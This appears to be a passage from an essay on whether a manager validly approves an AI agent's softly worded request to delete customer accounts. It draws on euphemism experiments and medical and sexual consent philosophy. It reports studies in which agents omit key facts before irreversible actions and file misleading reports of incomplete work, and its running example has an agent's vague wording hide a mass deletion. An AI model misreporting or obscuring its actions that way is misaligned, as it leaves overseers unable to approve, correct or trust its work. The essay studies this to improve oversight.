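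Saul's argument is about people who set out to deceive. If a language model produced "clean up" only because maintenance requests usually contain that phrase, it did not choose misleading over lying, and the comparison with George fails. The argument still weakens one defence of the request, that its words were true, because George's words were true too.

Most people seem to be more lenient than Saul. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) examined how 1,906 US residents responded to agreeable and disagreeable descriptions of the same actions. *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports that the participants considered both kinds of description largely honest and easy to tell apart from lies. They also judged people who used such wording about a well-known action to be considerably more moral and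 trustworthy than liars. Someone who words a plan softly therefore risks less of their reputation than someone who lies about it, even if the approver ends up equally mistaken. This doesn't refute Saul, whose claim is about what is right rather than what people think.

### Experiments on soft wording

Walker and colleagues ran four studies in which participants read short statements containing either a euphemism or a harsher term. For example, participants read that Emily worked either "at a meat processing plant" or "at a slaughterhouse". In the first two studies, they rated how much they agreed with the action and how true or deceptive the statement was. In the third, they judged the speaker. In the fourth, some also received factual details about the event.

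*The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), a thesis covering eight experiments with 4,828 people, reports that participants judged actions more favourably when the wording was agreeable. It concludes that details reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. That suggests soft wording would have more influence on a manager who sees only a one-line request than on one who also sees the number of accounts and the credit.

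A label can influence people even when the description of the act stays the same. Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) reports five experiments comparing the terms "torture" and "enhanced interrogation". Both liberals and conservatives responded more negatively to "torture", even when the accompanying descriptions were identical.

Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *‘Let’s call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, came closer to measuring a decision. They recruited 680 people in France through an online platform and randomly assigned them to four groups of 170. Two groups read about six unethical business practices, one in plain terms and the other in soft terms. Both groups rated each practice from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition against it.

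| Plain wording | Soft wording | Mean rating, plain / soft | Would sign petition, plain / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted a river | Discharged effluents in a river | 1.18 / 1.08 | 84% / 84% |
| Spread sewage sludge on farmland | Spread biosolids on farmland | 2.35 / 3.18 | 48% / 35% |
| Fired employees | Invited collaborators to continue their careers elsewhere | 3.52 / 4.71 | 11% / 6% |
| Paid officials a bribe | Paid officials a soft commission | 1.56 / 2.00 | 53% / 50% |
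| Supplier employs young children | Supplier hires young employees under the legal working age | 1.18 / 1.76 | 80% / 65% |
| Used moral harassment to make staff resign | Increased professional constraints, leading staff to leave | 1.11 / 3.00 | 81% / 28% |

Soft wording made five of the six practices seem less unethical, but "discharged effluents" into the river was rated slightly worse than "polluted" it. The petition results were less consistent. In a simple comparison of percentages, only the differences for sludge, child labour and harassment were statistically significant. Soft wording made bribery seem less unethical but barely changed people's willingness to sign, so judging an act less harshly does not always change what people decide about it.

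The largest effect, for harassment, came from omissions as well as word choice. In the plain version, the company harassed staff on purpose so that they would resign without compensation. The soft version left out the purpose and the compensation and called the departures voluntary, so a reader could hardly have worked out what had happened. "Soft commission" was easier to decode, because readers of both versions were told that €200,000 went to the officials awarding the contract. This fits the idea that euphemisms matter most when readers can't decode them. The child labour result fits less well, because the soft version added the fact that the workers were under the legal age, and people were still less willing to sign.

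Farrow and colleagues also expected that euphemisms would not work on people who regard companies as hypocritical, but they found no sign of this for the unethical practices. Someone who generally distrusts companies may still not notice which phrase to question.

These effects have two plausible explanations. One is Grice's, that readers treat the choice of word as evidence about the act. The other is that soft words cause less alarm, even in readers who know exactly what the act is. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the first. Participants read a report based on the allegations during Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and tended to give more support to whichever person the report called the victim. In three of the studies they also copied out the passage that had influenced them most, and the effect was reliable only among those who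 picked the wording about a victim. *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* supports the second explanation, reporting that euphemisms reduced a late brain response linked to reassessing an act that breaks a norm. The Ohio result also suggests that something other than missing information is involved.

Both explanations may be right. If so, adding the facts to a softly worded request would correct the approver's beliefs but might not make them as cautious as blunt wording would.

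None of these experiments tested approval. The participants judged what other people had done or might do. They had no duty to protect anything and no link to open, and their answers had no consequences. Most of the euphemisms also named acts that readers could recognize. Most Americans know what "enhanced interrogation" means, but the manager who was thinking of duplicates did not know what the act was. The experiments show that wording changes how people judge an act, but not how often it leads them to approve one they would otherwise refuse.

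### When the name of a condition changes the treatment

Medical studies are somewhat closer to approval, because participants choose something for themselves. *Impact of ductal carcinoma in situ terminology on patient treatment preferences* (Omer, Hwang and colleagues, 2013) compared names for a condition in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts of the breast. According to The ASCO Post's *Description of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ Affects Reported Treatment Preferences*, 394 healthy women read scenarios calling it "noninvasive breast cancer", a "breast lesion" or "abnormal cells". The treatments on offer and their outcomes were the same under each name.

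When the condition was called "cancer", 47% of the choices were for surgery, compared with 34% for "breast lesion" and 31% for "abnormal cells". Active surveillance (regular checks instead of immediate treatment) rose from 33% with "cancer" to 48% with either of the other names. The women were more educated and better with numbers than average, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain the result.

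Here the harsher word may be the misleading one. Omer and colleagues urged clinicians who say "cancer" to make sure patients understand how the condition differs from invasive cancer. If a frightening name leads someone to have surgery they would decline after considering the facts calmly, a milder name could give them a more accurate idea of their situation. So an agent can't make its requests accurate just by choosing the most alarming word. For example, "destroy customer data" would be a poor description of a plan to remove one duplicate account at a customer's request.

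Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, varied the name of a diagnosis and the amount of information separately. They asked 1,340 Australian men, and 1,435 women with male partners, to imagine a diagnosis of a low-risk prostate condition, called a "cancer", a "neoplasm" or a "lesion". Half received only a short description of four management options. The other half also saw charts showing how likely each option was to lead to sexual, bladder or bowel problems, or the spread of the disease.

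Among women with little information, 27.4% preferred surgery or radiation when the condition was called a "cancer" and 15.8% when it was called a "lesion". With the charts, the figures were 17.1% and 18.5%, with no clear difference. Among men, the change of word had little effect at either level of information. So the name mattered, at least among the women, when they had little other information. This resembles what Walker and colleagues found, and it suggests putting the number of accounts, the credit and the backup limit next to the Approve button in the storage request. Bell and colleagues showed participants the charts directly, so their result doesn't support leaving such facts behind a link.

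The way researchers present the names also affects the results. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, discusses a study in which 550 Australian adults responded in turn to three names for a thyroid condition. Across all answers, 19.6% chose to have the whole thyroid removed when the name included "cancer", and about half as many did with "lesion" or "abnormal cells". When the researchers counted only responses to the first name each person saw, 32.3% chose some form of surgery with "cancer" and 24.1% with "lesion", a difference that could have been due to chance. The two analyses counted different operations, but people may also respond more strongly to a word when they can compare it with another. A manager sees only the wording the agent chose, so the weaker result is more relevant.

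Xanthos points out that all such experiments on names use hypothetical choices, whereas real decisions also involve discussing the alternatives and living with the consequences. A real approver has more reason to be careful than a survey participant. But a manager who approves dozens of requests a day may give each one less thought than a participant gives to an imaginary diagnosis.

### How AI agents describe what they do

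Recent research on AI agents has mostly measured what they leave out or falsely claim, rather than how softly they word their plans. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools showed them something the user's request had not allowed for, such as a second matching record. In one set of tests, 12 agents went ahead anyway, and 11 of them told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of its runs involving an irreversible cancellation, but only after carrying it out.

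Agents also give misleading accounts of work they have finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of the runs they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. These are lies and omissions in the terms of the earlier list, if an AI system can lie. Although they occur after the work rather than before it, they give an approver little reason to assume that an agent will mention whatever matters.

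The scheme that *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) uses to code what service agents disclose can also be used to check a request for omissions. It treats a real consequence, including an amount, timing or an irreversible effect, as missing if the agent does not reveal it when the user has to decide. A separate category covers useful facts that an agent could look up for the user. The storage request would do badly on both because it didn't mention the backup limit or the credit that a simple query would have found.

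Some approval systems describe commands in ordinary language, which is easier to read than code but gives the system another chance to use a euphemism. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that Anthropic's coding agent describes complex commands this way, and that users can often ask for an explanation of a command and its risks before it runs. The handbook still advises users to ask what the command touches, whether its target is specific or a broad pattern, whether the operation is reversible, whether it could expose a credential, and whether a read-only step could provide the same information first. A manager could not answer any of these questions from the description "clean up stale records to free storage".

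The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 rules out both lies and false impressions created through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. It allows Claude to frame things compassionately, but not to mislead people, and tells it to generally avoid being deliberately vague. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models by default not to mislead users, and treat deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission.

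On whether true words can deceive, these rules are closer to Saul's view than to that of the participants in Walker's studies. But they mainly target deliberate deception. A model that writes "clean up stale records" out of habit might break neither rule, and the manager would be just as mistaken. There is also little testing of this kind of wording. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models and found that all 50 tested for fabrication and nine tested for omission. Only three touched on true but misleading statements, and none focused mainly on them.

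## What must the approver understand for the approval to be valid?

A manager who read "clean up stale records to free storage" could learn nothing from it about customers, credit or backups. Whether that makes the approval invalid depends on how much the agent had to disclose and how much the manager had to understand. Writers on medical consent have argued about both for decades.

### Three standards of disclosure

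Encyclopedia.com's entry *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* states that doctors need to disclose only material risks, the ones a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. Critics of informed-consent law have often complained that some procedures have more risks than a doctor could explain in a reasonable time, but according to the entry, this complaint misreads the requirement.

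The reasonable patient is only one possible measure of what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three legal standards:

- Under the professional standard, doctors must mention whatever members of their profession conventionally mention.
- Under the reasonable person standard, they must mention whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent.
- Under the individual standard, they must mention whatever this particular patient would find pertinent, given her own values, even if those values are unreasonable.

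The case for the storage request is strongest under the professional standard, at least in the first version of the example, where the manager was thinking of duplicates. If database engineers usually announce routine maintenance in a line like this one, the agent followed the convention. But engineers probably don't word a request to erase customer accounts the way they word one to clear temporary files, so it is doubtful that one convention covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that medicine has no professional convention about what to disclose, and that the standard has lost much of its influence with American, English and Welsh courts. Courts have also held that patients should decide which information is pertinent to them, and managers could make the same argument against relying on engineers' habits.

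The request fails the reasonable person standard. A reasonable manager at a retailer would want to know that the plan deletes customer accounts, roughly how many, that the company owes some of these customers money, and that nobody can undo the deletion after a week. The manager would not need to know the database table's name.

The individual standard could require even more. Suppose this manager is preparing a campaign to win back lapsed customers. The dormant accounts are then the campaign's mailing list, so they matter far more to this manager than to most, but the agent may have no information about the campaign. The standard also fits a manager less well than a patient. A patient may refuse an operation because of a superstition about the date, but a manager approves on the company's behalf, so the company's values should be the ones that count.

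The agent's supplier could reply that the full command was one click away. The work of Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill gives this reply some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that restoring trust and deterring abuse require only that people have ready access to the relevant information if they come to suspect abuse. The link provided access, but a manager who thinks the plan affects only duplicates has no reason to suspect anything. After seven days, opening the link would show what had happened but would not help reverse it.

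### Is fair disclosure enough?

Suppose nobody meant to hide anything. The supplier's engineers call any database entry without recent activity a "stale record", and the agent picked up the term from their code. The manager still takes it to mean a duplicate.

Faden and Beauchamp hold that an autonomous authorization requires substantial understanding. The manager did not have it, so on their account the consent fails, even though the phrase had an innocent origin.

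If valid consent requires patients to understand what doctors disclose, much of the consent that hospitals accept is invalid. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a survey of American patients in cancer trials. It found that 29% wrongly believed researchers had already proven the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. It also found that 64% did not recognize that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard care. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) points out that requiring such understanding would imply widespread malpractice. If no feasible reform could ensure that patients understand, the requirement would also rule out valuable treatment and research.

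Experts also hesitate to apply the strict view. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that agreed on a set of facts people must understand before giving samples to a biobank. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand all of these facts, even after reviewing the material and retaking a test on it. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them.

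Gopal Sreenivasan, Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer therefore put more weight on how the person asking for consent behaves. They think consent can be valid if that person treats the other fairly and gives them a real opportunity to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient who could follow her physician's simple explanation if she tried, but doesn't try. It is hard to blame the physician for her ignorance. On this approach, the manager's consent may be valid, because the manager could have opened the link or asked a question, and nobody cheated. Sreenivasan requires a basic description of what will happen, but "the agent will delete some old data" might be enough.

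Millum and Bromwich also separate disclosure from understanding, using a pair of cases. In the first, a researcher knows that a drug has risks A and B, and nobody yet knows about risk C. She discloses A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the second, she says the same thing but knows about C. The participant understands the same facts in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. The difference must therefore lie in what the researcher did. In the second case, she took control of a decision that belonged to him by withholding a relevant fact she knew.

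Millum and Bromwich call this fraudulent disclosure, although it requires no intention to defraud. A researcher can exert the same control by withholding information to spare someone worry, or by using jargon that most people predictably won't follow. Under their rule, the person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Using an engineering idiom satisfies this rule only if its users had no reason to expect managers to misread it.

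### What both sides must share

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) argues that fair disclosure is not sufficient for valid consent. The person consenting must also understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. In one example, a doctor asks her patient, "May I draw your blood?" He believes she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch it, and says yes. Although her wording was ordinary, he has not permitted her to use a needle.

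In a harder case, which involves a generic term, Vincent agrees to let his doctor insert "a needle" into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin needle of a blood test, but she uses a much larger one, which he would have refused. The consent form described the larger needle accurately, and she had offered to show it to him. For Millum and Bromwich, whether he consented depends on which category he and his doctor each took the word to cover in that setting. They need not have pictured the same needle. Vincent consented to the large one if he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, but not if he took it to mean only the thin kind.

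The same analysis applies to "stale records". It is unclear whether an AI agent means anything by a phrase, so we can use the command in place of the phrase's meaning.

| What the manager took "stale records" to cover | What the command deletes | What the approval permits |
|---|---|---|
| Any old database entries | Dormant customer accounts | Deleting the accounts |
| Duplicates and temporary entries | Old entries of every kind | Deleting only the duplicates and temporary entries |
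| Duplicates and temporary entries | Dormant customer accounts | Nothing |

The first version of the example belongs in the last row. The manager and the agent had no shared understanding of what the agent would delete, so the consent is invalid even though the agent used the idiom innocently. But if the manager had taken the phrase to cover any old entries, whatever they contained, the consent could be valid, provided the disclosure was fair. English courts similarly ask whether a patient understood a procedure "in broad terms".

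Millum and Bromwich disagree with Faden and Beauchamp about whether the approver must understand the surrounding facts. Suppose the request had clearly stated the backup limit, but a manager who knew that the accounts would be deleted had skimmed past it. Faden and Beauchamp would say that the manager lacked substantial understanding if the limit would have affected the decision. Millum and Bromwich would say that the consent was valid because the agent disclosed the limit and the manager knew what kind of act they were approving.

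Whether consent is valid is also a separate question from whether the person who relied on it is at fault. A doctor with no reason to suspect a misunderstanding may do nothing wrong by going ahead, even though the patient's consent was invalid. Likewise, the supplier in the innocent case may be blameless despite having had no permission.

The best reason for tolerating poor understanding in medicine, that medicine could not function otherwise, has little force when a manager approves an agent's plan. If the agent waits a day while the manager works out what the plan would delete, the company pays for a little more storage. The law scholar Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that even in medicine the law should emphasize technical disclosure less and require physicians to make sure that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

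Millum and Bromwich accept a weaker duty of this kind. In their example, Billy stares out of the window and barely skims the form before agreeing to a trial in which surgeons will implant a device in his brain. He may understand enough to consent, but it still seems wrong to enrol him without checking that he grasps the risks, because so much is at stake. An agent could similarly ask the manager to type what kind of data a mass deletion will remove before carrying it out.

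### The dealbreaker test

People who argue about a misleading request often use a simpler test: whether the approver would have refused the request if it had been worded plainly. A fact that would have led the approver to refuse is called a dealbreaker.

Tom Dougherty gave this idea its best-known defence in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He was attacking the common view that deceiving someone into sex is only a minor wrong if the lie is about something like hair colour, occupation or romantic intentions. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, set out his main argument roughly as follows:

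1. The rights people waive are the rights they intend to waive.
2. Their intentions have limits, many of them unstated. Someone who asks a friend to pierce their ears does not intend to permit the use of unsterilized equipment.
3. If a person objects to any feature of an event, the event falls outside those limits.
4. So when deception hides a dealbreaker, what happens is not what the person consented to.

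By this test, the manager who was thinking of duplicates did not consent to the deletion, because no sensible manager would trade 61,400 customer accounts for some storage. The test also explains why the credit seems to matter and the choice of database tool doesn't.

Its weakness is in the third step, which covers facts nobody knew. In Dougherty's own example, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent was invalid and that Candace wronged her, though blamelessly.

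In *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, Manson (2017) argues against Dougherty that people can give valid consent and later regret it. One example is a woman whose casual partner pestered her for weeks. Suppose a fully informed manager approves the deletion, and a month later a rival retailer closes and its customers start looking for somewhere else to shop. The manager may now wish the company could write to its old customers, but that regret doesn't undo the consent.

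Manson also distinguishes permission based on a false assumption from permission limited to a certain type of person or thing. A woman leaves clothes in the street with a note saying they are for Bob, who she thinks is homeless. Bob is in fact a well-paid professor who dresses badly. He doesn't wrong her by taking the clothes, although she wouldn't have offered them if she had known. If her sign had said "Free clothes for the homeless", he would have had no permission to take them. By the same reasoning, a manager who approves "delete the accounts on this list" permits the deletion of every account on it, even if she wrongly assumes that none holds credit. If she instead approves "delete the accounts that hold no credit", she hasn't permitted the deletion of any account that does.

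Manson also argues that dealbreakers vary in strength. Some lies tip a close decision, while others lead people into something they would never have accepted. He says Dougherty has not ruled out the view that only the second kind of deception invalidates consent. Bromwich and Millum reply that a deceived person has just as much reason to complain even if she would have agreed had her life been slightly different. This dispute makes no difference to most of the storage case, because losing the accounts is a strong dealbreaker. But the seven-day limit could be a weak one, because a manager who knew everything else might have accepted it after a moment's thought.

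### When an undisclosed dealbreaker defeats consent

Lazenby and Gabriel (2017), in *Permissible Secrets*, keep the dealbreaker as a necessary condition but deny that it is enough. They hold that a person has a claim to a dealbreaking fact only if three further conditions hold:

- The other party has no sufficiently strong interest in protecting the fact from scrutiny.
- The other party knows the fact, or is responsible for not knowing it.
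- The person has not waived or forfeited the claim.

They developed this account for sexual relations but expect it to apply in other areas. Their privacy condition protects, for instance, a woman who does not tell new partners that someone raped her as a teenager. It matters less in the storage case. An agent might have to withhold customers' names from a manager without clearance, but it could still say how many customers there are.

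The condition about knowledge matters more. Lazenby and Gabriel describe a man who agrees to use effective protection and then uses an out-of-date condom without checking it. They think his partner's consent is invalid because he should have known that the condom had perished, even though he didn't. An agent that could have found the unspent credit with a simple query is in a similar position. Millum and Bromwich disagree. They think a researcher cannot control someone's decision by withholding information she doesn't have, and that her negligence breaches a professional duty but leaves the consent valid. Lazenby and Gabriel's answer seems better suited to software agents, because otherwise a supplier could protect the validity of approvals by building agents that check very little.

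Third, Lazenby and Gabriel hold that people who ask no questions waive their claim to be told facts that the other party could not reasonably have expected to matter to them. The manager never mentioned the campaign to win back customers, so he or she cannot fairly complain that the agent didn't discuss it. But anyone working for a retailer should expect deleting customer accounts to matter, so the manager's silence did not waive the claim to be told about that.

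Consent can also fail without any deception if the person asking for it stays silent about the other person's mistake. In another of their cases, a woman learns from a friend that her date wrongly believes she is a Mormon and would not sleep with her otherwise. She didn't cause the belief, but she wrongs him by not correcting it. Suppose the manager had replied, "Good, those duplicates are a nuisance." An agent that read this and went ahead could not defend itself by saying it had never mentioned duplicates.

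Other philosophers have revised the test or what follows from failing it. *Elusive Consent* (2021) proposes asking whether the person who receives a yes justifiably believes that the other would consent given all the features of the encounter. Schaber (2021), in *In defense of the lenient view*, grants that there are good reasons to think deception about dealbreakers invalidates consent, but denies that such deception is always a serious wrong. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, argues that deception need not seriously undermine consent, in sex or in other areas of life.

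In the most defensible version of the test, from Bromwich and Millum, consent fails if the person asking deceptively conceals a fact that is decisive for the other person, and has reason to think it decisive. In their example, Yadira gets fifty dollars from an acquaintance by pretending to collect for refugee children. She knows he would refuse if he knew the money was for her. By contrast, Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so Courtney's consent was valid.

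The test is therefore most useful before approval. If an agent can predict that a plain description of the plan would be refused, it must state the fact that would lead to the refusal. The test is less reliable after the plan has been carried out, because almost any approver will sincerely believe they would have refused a plan that ended in disaster.

A manager who approves a vague request does not consent to the plan behind it just because they would have agreed to a plain request. Manson discusses a patient who consents to a medical examination and is instead the victim of a sexual act. He says that what she would have agreed to with full knowledge doesn't matter, because she did not consent to that act. Likewise, a manager who thought only of duplicates did not consent to deleting the dormant accounts, even if they would gladly have agreed to it.

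### Too much detail

An agent that tries to satisfy all these requirements by including everything may write a request too long for the approver to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this can happen with consent forms when doctors disclose every serious risk. Millum and Bromwich add that consent forms for research often look like a website's terms and conditions, which most people accept without reading closely. An approver would probably do the same with a request that listed 61,400 account numbers above the Approve button.

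O'Neill proposes that people first receive brief, accurate information, and that they be able to ask for as much detail as they want and to withdraw their consent. She thinks consent is meant to protect people from deception and coercion, and that giving them control over the information and the decision does this better than a longer form. Millum and Bromwich similarly advise researchers to begin with the facts they can reasonably expect to be relevant, and then to ask whether the participant wants more. They welcome a revision of the Common Rule, the American regulations on research with human subjects, that requires researchers to start with a "concise and focused presentation of the key information".

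The storage request already had roughly this layered form, with a link to the details and a week of backups, but its first layer gave the manager no reason to open the second.

Irreversible deletion weakens O'Neill's remedy because it removes the chance to withdraw. A participant in a drug trial can leave before the next injection, but a deletion happens once, so withdrawing consent helps only while a backup exists. The manager must also notice the mistake in time. A manager who believes the agent removed duplicates won't look for missing customers, and the first complaint might come weeks later, when a customer tries to spend some credit.

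A brief first layer can leave some things out if people can correct a mistake later. Otherwise, it has to include every known fact that would probably change the decision. Alternatively, the company could restore the chance to withdraw by having the agent disable the accounts for three months before deleting them. Any customer who tried to log in during that time would reveal the problem. Being able to reverse the loss is worth the delay in saving storage.

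### Rewriting the request

A better request might read:

> Delete 61,400 customer accounts and their order histories to free storage. These customers have not logged in for 24 months. The company still owes unspent credit to 2,300 of them. Backups allow recovery for seven days; after that, the loss is permanent.

This takes 42 words instead of seven. It covers six items, each of which answers a problem with the original.

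The operation is "delete", which the manager can't confuse with archiving or merging.

Describing the object as "customer accounts and their order histories" gives the manager and the agent the shared understanding that Millum and Bromwich require. It also mentions the loss of the order histories, which "accounts" alone might not bring to mind.

The number lets the manager judge how much care the decision needs. It can also expose an error in the command, because a manager who expected a few hundred dormant accounts would stop on seeing 61,400.

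The word "customer" identifies the owner by showing that the data concerns people outside the company who may have claims of their own. It may also remind the manager that someone else in the company has to approve such deletions.

Reversibility determines whether the manager can rely on correcting a mistake later.

The known exceptions are the accounts that fit the rule for deletion but differ in a way that matters, here the 2,300 with credit. The agent has to look for them before asking for approval. It can't find every exception, but it should tell the approver what it hasn't checked, such as whether any customer has an open refund claim.

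The request should also offer options besides yes and no. Manson points out in *The Scope of Consent* that people clarify and negotiate what they are permitting, as when a camera's owner agrees to lend it but wants it back in five days. A button reading "Delete all except accounts with credit" would let the manager do the same. The full command, the list of accounts and the name of the database tool can stay behind the link.

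Few requests need this much detail. One accurate line is enough for a plan to clear temporary files that the system will recreate tomorrow.

### Do clearer screens lead to better approvals?

Some experimental evidence suggests that they do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices.

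The researchers compared four approval screens, each used by 20 people. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organized them around a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

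| Screen | Comprehension | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, people using the consequence statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people using the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The difference in comprehension between these two screens was also compatible with no effect. Hossain and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and warn that their estimates are imprecise because only 20 people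 used each screen.

The study did not test euphemisms, and its unsafe requests were often unsafe because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. Half of the study's requests were unsafe, whereas a manager who almost never sees a dangerous one may stop reading closely. Still, the screen with the short description is the most like the original storage request, and people who saw it approved more than half of the unsafe actions.

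Hossain and colleagues also point out that reviewers have to trust a statement of the consequence, so a confident but wrong statement could mislead them. They therefore took the facts from a record of what the agent had done, rather than from the agent's description of it, and linked each statement to its evidence. In the rewritten storage request, the figure of 61,400 should likewise come from running the command's selection rule without deleting anything, and a link should open the accounts the rule found.

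Plain words do not guarantee a careful decision, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance for plainly named categories such as "spend money" and "delete something", choosing whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action separately.

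The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions were referred to a person. Of the 148 that went ahead, a person had approved 133. The conditions differed in several ways, so Yan does not attribute the result to the category names. But a person deciding case by case still needs the details of each case, because "delete something" could mean deleting a duplicate entry or 61,400 customer accounts.

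## Whose reading of the words decides what was approved?

Many requests will stay vague whatever the guidelines recommend, so someone will have to decide afterwards what an approval covered. An action may fall outside the approval's scope, as when someone with permission to borrow a car also takes the owner's boat. The approval itself may also be invalid, as when someone borrows the car after hiding a driving ban from the owner.

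The two failures require different evidence. The dispute about the boat depends on what the owner's words covered, so the borrower's honesty about everything else doesn't help, whereas the dispute about the car depends on what the borrower disclosed. The owner's choices also differ. An owner who learns about the ban can cancel the loan of the car or let it stand, but has no such choice about the boat, which was never lent. Similarly, a manager who knowingly approved deleting dormant accounts, and learns about the unspent credit on the third day, can restore the accounts or accept the loss. A manager who permitted only the removal of duplicates never approved the larger deletion, so there is no approval to reconsider.

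We can't tell which failure has occurred until we know what the approval covered, which is hard to determine when the two sides understood the words differently.

### Intention, communication or evidence

Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) compares three answers to this question. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, describes the book as an attempt to reconcile two attractive ideas, that people should control what they consent to and that others should not find it too hard to know what that is.

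One answer is that an act falls within the scope of someone's consent if that person intends to release the other from the duty not to do it. This gives people control over what they consent to, without which control over whether they consent would matter little. Larry Alexander, Heidi Hurd and Peter Westen hold that consent is purely an attitude. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), they accept that a promise must be communicated to the person it is made to, but deny that consent works like a promise. In Dougherty's counterexample, an anarchist is willing to let anyone use their property but has never told anybody, and a joyrider who breaks into the anarchist's car still takes it without consent.

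Another answer is that consent must be successfully communicated. It covers an act if the other person correctly interprets the person consenting as intending to permit that act. The argument is that we don't really control what other people do unless they act because we consented.

Both answers require the person giving consent to have intended to permit the act, and Dougherty rejects that requirement. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates why with a host who tells a guest, "Please, bring your dog!" The host thinks the dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. The guest may bring it even if the host meant to exclude Labradors, because the public meaning of the words overrides private intentions.

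The agent's supplier could compare this host to the manager who was thinking of duplicates, but the cases differ in two ways. "Your dog" plainly means whichever dog the guest has, but "stale records" does not plainly mean customer accounts. The host also chose the words, while in the storage case the side that wanted permission chose them. In a closer example from Woodard, one person proposes oral sex in slang, and the other agrees, believing the phrase means a kiss on the neck. Woodard thinks that if the details are filled in a certain way, Dougherty's account would count this as consent to oral sex. Few people would accept that result, and Dougherty wants to avoid saying that anyone can consent to sex by accident.

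### The Due Diligence Principle

Dougherty now thinks the scope of consent depends on evidence, a view that replaces his earlier one about dealbreakers. He thinks consent matters because the person who receives it can use it to justify their behaviour to the person who gave it. If you ask someone to walk your dog and then complain that they took it out of your house, they can point to your request. For Dougherty, consent is behaviour that expresses the giver's will, either by permitting something or by asking for it. Someone who clicks Approve arguably does both, since they allow the agent to run the plan and tell it to go ahead.

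His Due Diligence Principle states that an act falls within the scope of consent at a given time if and only if:

1. The giver is consenting at that time, or did so earlier and has not withdrawn the consent.
2. The available reliable evidence gives enough support to the interpretation that the giver means the consent to apply to the other person's doing this act.
3. The enhanced reliable evidence also gives enough support to that interpretation.

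Evidence is reliable if both people must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include conventions, earlier conversations and what the receiver knows about the giver, and none of these automatically outranks the others. Ichikawa defines available evidence as the relevant evidence the receiver has, while Woodard also includes evidence within the receiver's reach that the receiver hasn't noticed. Enhanced evidence is what the receiver would have after making all the checks the situation requires. The more harm a misunderstanding could do, the more support the interpretation needs.

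Either the second or the third condition can fail while the other holds. The third fails if a doctor has good evidence that a patient agreed to a biopsy, but one more question would show that the patient meant something else. If the patient did mean the biopsy but the doctor's evidence is too weak, the second condition fails until the doctor asks and the patient confirms it.

Both conditions fail for the manager who was thinking of duplicates. The agent relied on a click approving a phrase with an obvious harmless reading, which is weak support for an irreversible mass deletion. If the agent had asked, "Do you mean customer accounts?", the manager would have said no.

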